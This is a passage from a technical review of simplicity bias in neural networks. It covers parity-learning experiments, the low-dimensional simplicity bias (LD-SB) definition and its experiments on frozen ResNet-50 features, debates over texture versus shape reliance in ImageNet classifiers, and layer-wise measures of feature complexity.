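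The theory also assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, so it predicts a sudden switch. The trained networks switched gradually, probably because a network near the switching point can use part of the digit and still benefit from colour. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks often have several interacting, partly predictive features, and that such tasks may have no single dominant one.

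### Parities that get harder one bit at a time

Paren tested a family of features whose difficulty depends on one number, d. Each feature is a string of d bits, and its value depends on whether the number of ones among about half of those bits is odd or even. A network must learn from examples which bits matter. There are 252 possible sets of relevant bits for d = 10 and 12,870 for d = 16, so longer strings make a feature less available. Paren set a feature's predictive power by flipping a chosen fraction of the labels.

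Paren compared fully connected networks with small transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. With 8,000 training examples, both reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples, the fully connected networks learned 22-bit parities, but transformers trained for the same 10,000 steps got worse. The table gives the transformers' accuracy on an 18-bit parity. Under the scaled budget, the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of examples.

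| Training examples | Fixed budget: training | Fixed budget: test | Scaled budget: training | Scaled budget: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and a fixed number of training steps, the transformers memorised the training set without learning the parity. With 80,000 examples, they had enough data but could not fit even the training set in 10,000 steps. Learning from few examples is therefore different from learning in few steps, and anyone measuring simplicity has to specify which they mean.

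The two architectures also traded off availability and predictive power differently. The transformers were less sensitive to noise than the fully connected networks, but more sensitive to longer parities. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation.

When the data contained two parities, both kinds of network used the better predictor once they had at least 80,000 examples, if the transformers' training budget grew with the data. This fits the compression account. In a harder test, Paren combined five short parities, each 60 per cent predictive, with one longer parity that was always right. Both kinds of network fitted 8,000 training examples almost perfectly but usually failed to use the reliable parity if it had 10 or more bits. Unlimited fresh examples helped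 the fully connected networks, but the transformers often did worse. More data should favour the better predictor, but only helps if the network can find it within its training budget.

### Does "simple" just mean "learned early"?

Some of these measures are based on how easily a network learns. Marty and colleagues describe a simple model as one that a network learns from few samples. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) defines a feature's complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn it. Both definitions risk the circularity of the feature-sieve proposal, which makes it true by definition that networks learn simple features first.

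| Measure | What researchers determine | Does it depend on the learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | Pieces needed to classify by one feature | No |
| Amplification and nesting | Settings of the data generator | No |
| Parity length | Number of bits | No |
| Linear decodability | Accuracy of a linear classifier on untrained activations | Yes |
| Description length | Excess bits while a network learns the feature alone | Yes |
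| Training time | Steps needed to learn the feature | Yes |

The best reply is to measure how easily a network learns each feature alone, and then predict what it will do when both are present. The prediction could fail, because learning colour quickly doesn't imply ignoring shape. A network that needs 100 examples to learn colour and 10,000 to learn shape might use both once it had seen 10,000.

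Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, began with sequences of ten numbers in which a target feature always determined the label. A spurious feature, the presence of the number 2, matched the target except in a controlled share of examples, the counterexamples. They used prequential coding to measure the description length of each feature separately. It was about 0.4 kilobits for the spurious feature, 0.29 kilobits for one target (the presence of the number 1) and 398 kilobits for another (whether the first and last numbers were equal). With the easy target, the network learned to ignore the spurious feature when only 0.1 per cent of the training examples were counterexamples. With the hard target, it kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large share of the data.

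Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pre-trained language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was whether a word such as "ever" appeared in a context that allows it, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence contained a negation. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. They caution that these results do not show that ease of extraction *causes* a model to use a feature. To show that, researchers would have to change how easy a feature is to extract while holding everything else fixed, as Hermann and colleagues did with amplification.

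Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data in which a complex core feature always determined the label and a simpler spurious feature usually agreed with it. The networks learned the spurious feature sooner, and its presence slowed their learning of the core feature. But with unlimited fresh data, they eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed 99 per cent of the time. The claim that networks ignore complex features was therefore false in this case.

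Order of learning also doesn't account for all the effects of complexity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two unrelated features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variation.

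Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the many ways of computing a hard feature. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". Lampinen and colleagues therefore counted all the variation that depended on any combination of the four inputs. This removed the gap when the network had learned the hard feature first, but a large gap remained when it had learned both features together. Complexity in this experiment involves the number of possible solutions as well as the time needed to find one. However, the experiment measures how strongly a network represents features it has to report, and does not test which of two competing features it would use.

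Simplicity can be measured without reference to any learner, for example by the length of the shortest program that computes a feature, but such a measure would predict networks' behaviour badly in some cases. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output is believed to be indistinguishable from random bits by any efficient algorithm. A feature computed this way would have a short description, but no network of practical size could be expected to learn it. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the structure in data depends on the computing power of the observer.

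Qiu and colleagues give a less extreme example. The parity of d inputs and a "staircase" function of d inputs use the same number of variables, so counting variables would rate them equally simple. But the difficulty of learning the parity grows exponentially with d, while that of the staircase grows only polynomially. This is because the staircase contains simpler terms, and learning these helps a network learn the harder ones, whereas the parity has no simpler terms to learn first.

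The circularity objection therefore fails against predictions about competing features, but it still applies to explanations. Saying that a network ignored shape because shape took more bits to learn doesn't explain why shape took more bits. Amplification, nesting and parity length come closer to explaining this, but they exist only because someone built them into the data. Description length applies more widely, but Marty and colleagues' method requires shuffling everything except one feature, which researchers can do only where they already know the features.

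## Can simplicity bias be defined without first listing the features?

In 2023, Morwani and colleagues proposed a definition that replaces the list of features with a subspace, a small set of directions in input space. A classifier meets the definition if its predictions depend only on those directions, even though the remaining directions also carry information about the label. They call this low-dimensional simplicity bias, or LD-SB.

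### Three conditions

A direction corresponds to a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, such as the first coordinate alone or the average of all of them. A projection matrix P keeps the part of an input x that lies in a chosen subspace and removes the rest. The matrix P⊥ keeps what P removes, so Px + P⊥x = x.

Suppose a classifier f receives inputs with d coordinates, and x and x′ are two inputs drawn independently from the data. The classifier has LD-SB if some projection matrix P meets three conditions, for small ε₁ and ε₂:

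- Size: P keeps only k dimensions, and k is much smaller than d.
- Swap: with probability at least 1 − ε₁, f predicts the same class for Px + P⊥x′ as for x.
- Remainder: a new classifier, trained on P⊥x with the original labels, has an accuracy within ε₂ of f's.

For example, suppose the inputs have three coordinates and P keeps only the first. If x = (2, 5, 1) is a swan and x′ = (−3, 4, 7) is a bear, the mixed input Px + P⊥x′ is (2, 4, 7). A classifier that meets the swap condition will almost always label such a mixture "swan", even though two of its three numbers come from the bear.

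Without the size condition, P could keep everything, so the mixed input would be x itself and every classifier would pass. The remainder condition excludes classifiers that ignore only useless directions. To check this condition, researchers remove the subspace from every input, which turns x into (0, 5, 1), and train a new classifier on the result. If the new classifier does about as well as the original, the original was ignoring useful information.

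The swap resembles the one in randomised accuracy, but P can be any subspace found by analysing the network, so the experimenter does not need to know what the swapped parts mean. Morwani and colleagues also compare each new prediction with the old one instead of with the label. The two measures are closely related, because a swap that changes 6 per cent of predictions can change the accuracy by at most 6 percentage points.

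### One linear coordinate among many

Morwani and colleagues proved that LD-SB occurs in data that follow the independent features model, in which each coordinate of the input is one feature. The joint distribution of inputs and labels is

p(x, y) = r(y) · q₁(x₁|y) · q₂(x₂|y) · … · q_d(x_d|y)

Here r(y) is the share of each class, and qᵢ is the distribution of coordinate i within a class. Within a class, the coordinates are independent, so if whiteness and neck length were two coordinates, whiter swans would be no more likely than other swans to have long necks. Statisticians have long used this model for naive Bayes classifiers, and the data in Shah and colleagues' theorem are a special case of it.

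The theorem makes three assumptions about the coordinates:

- A single threshold on x₁ separates the classes. Positive examples have x₁ ≥ γ, negative ones have x₁ ≤ −γ, and both classes reach these limits.
- No single threshold on any other coordinate separates them. In each of these coordinates, 0 can occur in the negative class, and both −1 and +1 can occur in the positive class.
- At least one of the other coordinates still determines the label perfectly, though it takes a nonlinear boundary to use it.

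The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, infinitely many of them, and trains in the rich regime on the cross-entropy loss. Chizat and Bach showed in 2020 that if training converges in this setting, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier. "Margin" here means the smallest value of y·f(x) over the data when the size of the weights is fixed, not a distance from the decision boundary. For γ ≥ 1, and for data with bounded density and support, Morwani and colleagues proved that there is only one such classifier:

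f(x) = [φ(γx₁ + 1) − φ(1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²))

The formula uses only x₁, no matter how many other coordinates could separate the classes. Swapping all the others doesn't change the score, so the swap condition holds with k = 1 and ε₁ = 0. The remainder condition holds with ε₂ = 0 because another coordinate also determines the label.

The proof uses a mixture of the examples that are hardest to classify. In the negative one, x₁ is −γ and every other coordinate is 0. In the positive ones, x₁ is γ and the other coordinates take every combination of +1 and −1. The negative example makes up half of the mixture, and the positive ones share the other half equally. Averaged over this mixture, the product of a hidden unit's output and the label is at most √(1 + γ²)/4. Only two units reach that maximum, and both have zero weight on every coordinate except x₁. The total weight is limited, and weight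 on another coordinate gains too little because +1 and −1 are equally common there and their effects partly cancel. A network's score is an average over its units, so no network can have a larger margin than √(1 + γ²)/4, the margin of the classifier in the formula.

This theorem covers many more datasets than the one by Shah and colleagues, which allowed only one nonlinear coordinate, and it still holds if the data are rotated. But it assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that training converges, while Shah and colleagues proved their result for finite networks after a bounded number of training steps.

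The condition γ ≥ 1 also gives x₁ an advantage in scale. The classes are at least 2 apart along x₁ but at most 1 apart along any other coordinate, because 0 occurs in one class and ±1 in the other. Hermann and colleagues found that networks prefer amplified features, so the theorem does not isolate the effect of linearity.

### The lazy regime

In the lazy regime the weights hardly move, so they cannot align with a single direction. Morwani and colleagues proved a result for this regime too, but only for one narrow family of datasets. In these datasets, the first coordinate is γy, and each of the others is 0 in the negative class and +1 or −1 in the positive class. The number of coordinates d must be large, and γ must be at least 7 but smaller than a small constant times √d.

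They analysed the maximum-margin classifier for the neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network. This classifier predicts the positive class if x₁ is 0.73 or more and the negative class if x₁ is −0.95γ or less, whichever example supplied the other coordinates. In the data, x₁ is either γ or −γ, so it determines the prediction on every mixed input. The other coordinates may still change the scores, which they cannot do in the rich-regime theorem.

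Such a classifier is easy to attack because moving x₁ from γ to −0.95γ reverses its prediction. A classifier that used the other coordinates could have a margin that grows like √d.

Both proofs rely on knowing which solution training reaches. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, and proving that its error falls to zero doesn't identify which one it learns. According to Morwani and colleagues, theorists can precisely identify the solution in the rich regime only for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, there are proofs that training reaches a global minimum, but nobody has characterised which one. Morwani and colleagues consider that characterisation essential for extending their theorem.

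### Counting directions with effective rank

The rich-regime theorem implies that every unit's weights eventually point along x₁, so the first layer's weight matrix has rank 1. But after finite training, small weights remain in other directions, and the ordinary rank counts each of these directions fully. Morwani and colleagues therefore used the effective rank, a smooth count of directions that Roy and Vetterli introduced in *The Effective Rank* (2007).

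The calculation starts from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which measure how strongly the matrix responds to each of its main input directions. In the version that Morwani and colleagues used, direction i has the share pᵢ = σᵢ²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), and

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. If only two singular values are nonzero and their squares are in the proportion 0.9 to 0.1, the sum in brackets is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.325. The effective rank is then e^0.325, or about 1.38, while the ordinary rank is 2.

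Roy and Vetterli computed the shares from the singular values without squaring them. In the same example, the singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is about 1.75. Effective ranks from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies computed the shares the same way.

The effective rank also depends on the weights alone. A direction with small weights can still affect the output if the data vary widely along it, so a low effective rank doesn't guarantee that a network will pass the swap test.

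### A small network on top of a frozen one

Morwani and colleagues first used a frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to convert each image into 2,048 numbers. They then trained a network with 100 hidden ReLU units, called a head, to classify the images from these numbers instead of the pixels. They chose this set-up partly because engineers often adapt large pretrained models to small datasets, and the adapted model may leave some of the pretrained features unused.

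A head with 100 units can respond to at most 100 of the 2,048 directions, so a small k should be compared with 100, not 2,048. For the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the head had 8,000 units, so this limit did not apply.

The other datasets were Waterbirds, MNIST-CIFAR, Imagenette and a two-class version of Imagenette (tench, a fish, against English springer dogs). In the rich regime, the first layer's effective rank fell sharply during training. The researchers defined P as the subspace spanned by that layer's strongest input directions, then mixed pairs of inputs.

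| Dataset | k | Accuracy | Predictions changed by swapping the rest | Predictions changed by swapping the subspace | Accuracy of second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Imagenette | 1 | 93.4% | 6.4% | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.7% | 12.0% | 89.9% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 90.3% | 6.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 5.4% | 45.2% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 72.0% | 13.1% | 99.8% | 69.6% |

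Swapping the subspace changed predictions about as often as replacing the whole image would. Two random images belong to different classes about 50 per cent of the time with two equally common classes, and 90 per cent of the time with ten. The figure is roughly 36 per cent for Waterbirds, because only about 23 per cent of its training images show waterbirds. Swapping everything outside the subspace changed far fewer predictions. On two-class Imagenette, for example, accuracy after that swap must have been at least 87 per cent.

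The scores (logits) were less stable than the predictions. When the researchers swapped everything outside the subspace, the scores changed by 25 to 39 per cent of their size on the four smaller datasets and by 16 per cent on ImageNet. The published definition of LD-SB requires only stable predictions, but Shah and colleagues required stable scores, and by their standard the heads made some use of the other directions.

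The accuracy on Imagenette in the table is oddly low. Its ten classes are among the easier in ImageNet, and the same frozen network supported 72 per cent accuracy on all thousand classes. Morwani and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the Imagenette accuracies may reflect some detail of how they prepared the images.

In the lazy regime, the effective rank stayed high throughout training, and the researchers had to search for a suitable subspace. Keeping the trained head fixed, they looked for a P that minimised the average of

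L(f(Px), y) + λ·L(f(P⊥x), U)

where L is the cross-entropy loss, λ is a constant and U gives every class the same probability. A good P makes the head's predictions correct on the part inside the subspace and uninformative on the part outside it.

The search found subspaces of 1 to 15 dimensions for the four smaller datasets and of 200 dimensions for ImageNet. Swapping everything outside the subspace changed only 0.5 per cent of predictions on MNIST-CIFAR, but 18.2 per cent on ImageNet and 20.7 per cent on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds figure is more than half the 36 per cent expected from swapping whole images, so the subspace for that dataset is a poor summary of what the head uses.

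### Training a second network on the remainder

The second networks in the table received only P⊥x, the part of each input outside the subspace. Morwani and colleagues call this orthogonal projection procedure OrthoP. In the rich regime, the second network's accuracy was 0.4 to 2.4 points below the first's on four datasets and 7.7 points below on Imagenette. In the lazy regime, the gaps were between 0.5 and 3 points. The remaining directions therefore carried a lot of information about the labels.

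OrthoP can also be used to build ensembles. Morwani and colleagues took a weighted average of the logits of the first network and an OrthoP network, and tested this ensemble on noisy inputs. It was much more robust to noise than a pair of independently trained networks. An ensemble built with an earlier method, Evading-SB, was about as robust.

These tests added random noise to the 2,048 numbers, not to the images. They don't show whether the ensemble would recognise a polar bear or a landbird on water. Accuracy on Waterbirds wouldn't show this either, because the researchers weighted each combination of bird and background by its frequency in training, where most backgrounds match the bird.

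It is also doubtful that the second network used different features. The researchers measured what share of the more accurate network's mistakes the other network avoided. On two-class Imagenette, OrthoP raised this share to 21.2 per cent, from 3.9 per cent for independently trained networks. In the independent features model, however, the two networks' scores would be independent within each class, so the second network would have avoided roughly nine in ten of the first one's mistakes.

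The result for MNIST-CIFAR is more informative, because nothing links a badly written digit to an unusual photograph. If one network used only digits and the other only photographs, they would rarely fail on the same image. Instead, the second network avoided only 5.6 per cent of the first one's mistakes. It was also more accurate than GoogLeNet, which reached 95.4 per cent from the photographs alone in experiments by Shah and colleagues. The comparison is rough, since the first network made very few mistakes and GoogLeNet is a different network, but removing one direction most likely left the digit readable from others. Yunis suspected that blocking directions had the same problem in larger networks.

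### A single direction can combine many features

Every two-class linear classifier meets the size and swap conditions. Its score, w·x + b, depends on x only through the component of x along w, so k is 1 and ε₁ is 0 even if w gives equal weight to all 2,048 coordinates. With c classes, c − 1 directions are enough, because only the differences between the classes' scores affect the prediction.

By this count, a linear classifier would need one direction for two-class Imagenette, one for MNIST-CIFAR and nine for Imagenette. Morwani and colleagues found one, one and ten respectively in the rich regime. These small numbers may show little except that the heads were nearly linear. ResNet-50's final layer is a linear classifier on the same 2,048 numbers, so its training had already made ImageNet classes easy to separate linearly. The heads' predictions support this reading, since a linear classifier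 in the plane of a head's two strongest directions reproduced about 96 per cent of them on two-class Imagenette and 97 per cent on Waterbirds. The result for ImageNet is more informative, because 150 directions are far fewer than the 999 that a linear classifier could use.

Whether a linear classifier has LD-SB, then, depends only on the remainder condition, which gives the right answer in some cases. Suppose that each coordinate is the label plus independent normal noise of the same variance. The best classifier adds up all the coordinates, and what remains after removing that sum contains no information about the label. A second classifier given only the remainder could do no better than guess, so the first one doesn't have LD-SB. This is correct, because the first classifier used all the available information about the label.

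But suppose an input has 100 coordinates. In the positive class, fifty vary between 1 and 2 and the other fifty between 2 and 3. In the negative class, the signs are reversed. A classifier that adds up all 100 numbers is always right and depends equally on each. After we remove the sum, the second fifty are still larger on average than the first fifty in the positive class, and smaller in the negative class, so a second classifier can also be perfect. The first classifier therefore meets all three conditions even though it uses every coordinate.

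LD-SB also doesn't require the features in the subspace to be simple. A network that relies on a single 7-slab coordinate and ignores a linear one depends on one direction, and the remainder contains the linear coordinate. It therefore has LD-SB, even though the networks of Shah and colleagues did the opposite. A similar case can arise in practice. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes an experiment on data with two informative features, one linear and the other the distance from the centre of a plane. When the linear feature lay in a direction that suited the model poorly, the model learned the distance instead. A classifier that used only this distance would depend on two directions and leave a useful linear feature unused.

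### One number, but every direction

The definition can also miss a bias that is present. Suppose inputs point in random directions in a high-dimensional space, and positive examples have length 2 and negative ones length 1. A classifier that compares the length with 1.5 depends on a single number, but to compute that number it needs the input's component in every direction.

Let P keep 1 per cent of the directions. If x is positive and x′ is negative, the squared length of the mixed input is about 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, so the classifier labels the mixture negative, like x′. The prediction would follow x reliably only if P kept more than 58 per cent of the directions, which would violate the size condition. The classifier therefore doesn't have LD-SB, and adding an unrelated feature that it ignores would not change that.

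If we make the input's length a separate coordinate, the same classifier depends on one direction. LD-SB replaces the list of features with a choice of coordinates, and a nonlinear change of coordinates can change whether a classifier meets the definition. In the experiments, the frozen ResNet-50 supplied the coordinates. Its 2,048 numbers are unlabelled, so finding that a head uses one direction does not show whether that direction represents colour, shape or a mixture. Some mixed inputs may also be combinations that no photograph would produce.

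A different notion of rank works for the length example. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) defines the *bottleneck rank* of a function f as the smallest k for which f can be computed in two steps, f(x) = h(g(x)), with only k numbers passing from g to h. For the length classifier, g computes the length and h compares it with 1.5, so the rank is 1. But any classifier with a single score has a bottleneck rank of at most 1, because g can be the entire classifier. In two-class problems, the rank is therefore 1 whether a network uses one feature or fifty.

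### How small is small?

In their February 2023 preprint, Morwani and colleagues required the outputs on mixed inputs to stay approximately the same and the second model to reach high accuracy. In the version published later that year, they replaced "approximately" and "high" with ε₁ and ε₂, but specified only that these are small. They also required only that k be "much smaller than d". The theorems don't depend on how small ε₁ and ε₂ must be, because both errors are exactly zero.

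The missing thresholds matter on real data. For the definition to hold on Imagenette in the rich regime, ε₁ must be at least 0.12 and ε₂ at least 0.077, and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether these values are small. Researchers can also reduce one error at the expense of the other by changing the size of the subspace. A larger subspace tends to make predictions more stable but leaves less information for the second network. Reporting both errors for a range of k would be more informative than a yes or no.

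*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists low-dimensional input projections among earlier measures that rely on carefully controlled datasets and on model performance. LD-SB does depend on performance, since checking the remainder condition requires labels and a second trained network. But the claim about datasets is too strong for LD-SB, because ImageNet was not built around chosen features.

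### Deeper networks

Morwani and colleagues also trained heads with two and three hidden layers. The effective rank of the weight matrices again fell during training, but less in the early layers. They leave extending their results to deeper networks and finite widths to future work.

Some theoretical results for very deep networks do point towards low rank, though in the nonlinear sense. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* studies the representation cost of a function, which is the smallest sum of squared weights that a network needs to compute it. As depth grows, this cost divided by the depth approaches a value between the function's Jacobian rank, the lower bound, and its bottleneck rank, the upper bound. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent ways in which small changes to an input can move the output. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck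 rank* (2025) proves similar bounds for residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, in the limit of infinite depth.

A penalty on large weights should therefore push very deep networks towards functions of low rank. These results concern the smallest weights that can represent a given function, and gradient descent may not find them. The results also include no counterpart to the remainder condition, so low rank alone wouldn't show that a network had ignored anything useful.

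## What can be learned from natural images, where no features are built in?

To study ordinary photographs, researchers need a substitute for the list of built-in features. Some choose a few cues, such as shape, texture and colour, and alter photographs to remove or replace them. Others extract features from the hidden layers of a trained network, or measure how simple the network's function is as a whole. Their results support a graded preference for simplicity, but the strong claim that networks ignore everything except the simplest feature is much harder to test with these methods.

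### Texture against shape

A well-known result is that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, VGG-16 matched the texture 83 per cent of the time, ResNet-50 78 per cent, GoogLeNet 69 per cent and AlexNet 57 per cent, while people matched the shape 96 per cent of the time.

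Hermann and Lampinen objected that texture might be the better predictor in ImageNet, and some of the original results support this. Geirhos and his co-authors also tested BagNets, networks that can use only small patches of an image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for ResNet-50. A patch that small can't show the outline of most objects, so fine local detail must predict the labels well.

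The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture uninformative. The same BagNet, trained and tested on these images, scored only 10.0 per cent. When a ResNet-50 was trained on them, 81 per cent of its matching answers on the conflict images matched the shape, up from 22 per cent. The bias towards texture therefore depends on the training data and is not fixed by the architecture.

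A preference for texture is also a doubtful example of simplicity bias. Hermann and Lampinen rank colour as the simplest feature, followed by shape and then texture. By this ranking, networks trained on ImageNet prefer the more complex cue when they favour texture over shape.

### Removing a cue instead of replacing it

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the result itself. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as ResNet-50.) They point out that the "texture" in the conflict images often includes colour and pieces of outline. It also fills the background, which gives a network more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

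They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of patches and shuffled the patches, using a coarse grid for global shape and a finer one for local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

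| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this dependence. Conflict images show which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes, whereas suppression tests show how much it relies on a cue when all the cues indicate the same class.

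The colour results are the most relevant to simplicity bias. Colour was the simplest cue in Hermann and Lampinen's ranking, yet removing it harmed every network in the table less than suppressing any other cue did. Greyscale conversion removes colour completely, so weak suppression can't explain this. The more likely reason is that colour predicts ImageNet classes poorly. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, where colour is often diagnostic, removing it reduced accuracy substantially on most datasets. Reducing texture did much more harm on satellite and aerial photographs than on everyday photographs. On natural images, then, how well a cue predicts the label seems to matter more than how simple it is.

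### How the design of the test can produce the conclusion

The comparison between shape and texture is weaker because the two alterations differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues checked the alterations by measuring fine detail and edge structure. On a scale where the original image scores 1, the bilateral filter left a texture score of about 0.52, while fine-grained shuffling left a shape score of about 0.18. A network that relied on both cues equally could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling, because the shuffling removed more shape than the filter removed texture.

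Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image by handcrafted measurements of its patterns at several scales and positions, and found the combinations of these measurements that best separated the 16 categories. For any set of images, let J be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

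SDI = 1 − J(altered images)/J(original images)

If an alteration lowers J from 4 to 3, for example, the semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0.25. When Jiang and colleagues compared alterations with similar SDI values, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from reduced texture than from disrupted shape, the opposite of the earlier conclusion.

However, they also replaced the alterations, using Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter and smooth warping instead of shuffled patches, which create false edges. Gaussian blur weakens outlines as well as textures. Even at a single setting of each alteration, before any matching by SDI, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. The new alterations may therefore account for much of the reversal.

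Jiang and colleagues chose the separating combinations using the same 800 images on which they measured J, with up to 512 numbers per image. With so many numbers and so few images, the categories can look well separated partly by chance. The index may then measure how far an image has moved as well as how much useful information it has lost. The index also requires choosing measurements to represent the categories, which amounts to choosing features.

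A single system can produce all three conclusions. Suppose a toy network adds shape evidence and texture evidence, each equal to 1 in an ordinary photograph, and recognises the object if the total is at least 1.25.

- In a conflict image, style transfer leaves the texture at 1 but weakens the shape to 0.7. The network chooses the texture.
- Shuffling removes 80 per cent of the shape, which leaves a total of 1.2, and light smoothing removes half of the texture, which leaves 1.5. The network fails only when its shape evidence is reduced, so it seems to depend on shape.
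- Mild warping removes half of the shape, which leaves 1.5, and strong blur removes 80 per cent of the texture, which leaves 1.2. Now the network seems to depend on texture.

The network gives both cues the same weight throughout. Only the amount of each cue in the test images has changed.

The shape-preference score for conflict images also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. When they let ImageNet networks choose among all their classes, the networks named the shape in only 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent. The well-known texture-bias percentages therefore describe a minority of the networks' unrestricted answers.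 People also had trouble with the images, and agreed with one another much less about the textures than about the shapes.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of 6,000 cue images from 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. They score a network by how highly it ranks the correct class among all its classes. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But the researchers chose classes with clearly recognisable cues and aimed to make shapes and textures about equally recognisable, so a score near one half for a typical network may partly reflect those choices. The images are more useful for comparing networks than for deciding whether networks in general prefer texture.

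### Ten thousand features from one network

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) took features from a ResNet-50 network instead of naming cues in advance. The network classified 78.9 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Each feature is a direction in the network's last hidden layer, with a number for each image that measures how strongly the direction is present. A dictionary learning algorithm approximated the layer's activations as sums of 10,000 such directions with non-negative weights, or about five directions per unit in the layer.

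They measured a feature's complexity by how early in the network a linear probe can recover it. If the network has n layers, a feature z has complexity

K(z) = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)/n

Here I₁ is the information about z that a linear probe can extract from the first layer, I₂ the information it can extract from the second, and so on. Each value measures how much better the probe's best predictions of z are than the best it could make without seeing the image. Restricting the decoder to linear probes is essential, because a decoder with unlimited computing power could compute every feature from the raw pixels, as the network itself does, and all features would then be equally simple.

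For example, suppose a network has four layers. A feature with values of 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 has a complexity of 0.1, because it is available almost from the start. A feature with values of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 has a complexity of 0.7.

To see what the features represented, Fel and colleagues grouped them into 150 clusters and examined 30. The simple features included the colours of grass and sky, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Those of medium complexity included parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for people. The most complex included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. Simple features mostly passed from early layers to the last through the network's shortcut connections, which copy a layer's activations forward unchanged. The network built up complex features gradually.

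Complex features also tended to appear later in training. The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late a linear probe could recover it was close to 0.5. This agrees with the order of learning in constructed data, but only loosely, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

### Are important features simple, or do they become simple?

The network's last layer is linear, so each feature adds a measurable amount to a class's score. Fel and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the average size of this contribution. By the end of training, complex features tended to be less important than simple ones, as expected from simplicity bias.

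But the relationship was absent after the first pass through the training data. As training continued, the average complexity of all features rose and then levelled off, while the complexity of the most important 1 per cent fell. Important features also became available in earlier layers, a process the researchers compare to sedimentation.

This makes the result hard to interpret as a preference for simple features. If training moves important features to earlier layers, they score as simple partly because they are important. Hermann and Lampinen avoided this problem by measuring simplicity before training. Fel and colleagues assume that every layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, and their measure overestimates complexity when a layer does not. They acknowledge that this assumption fails early in training, so some of the apparent simplification may be a change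 in how the network stores a feature.

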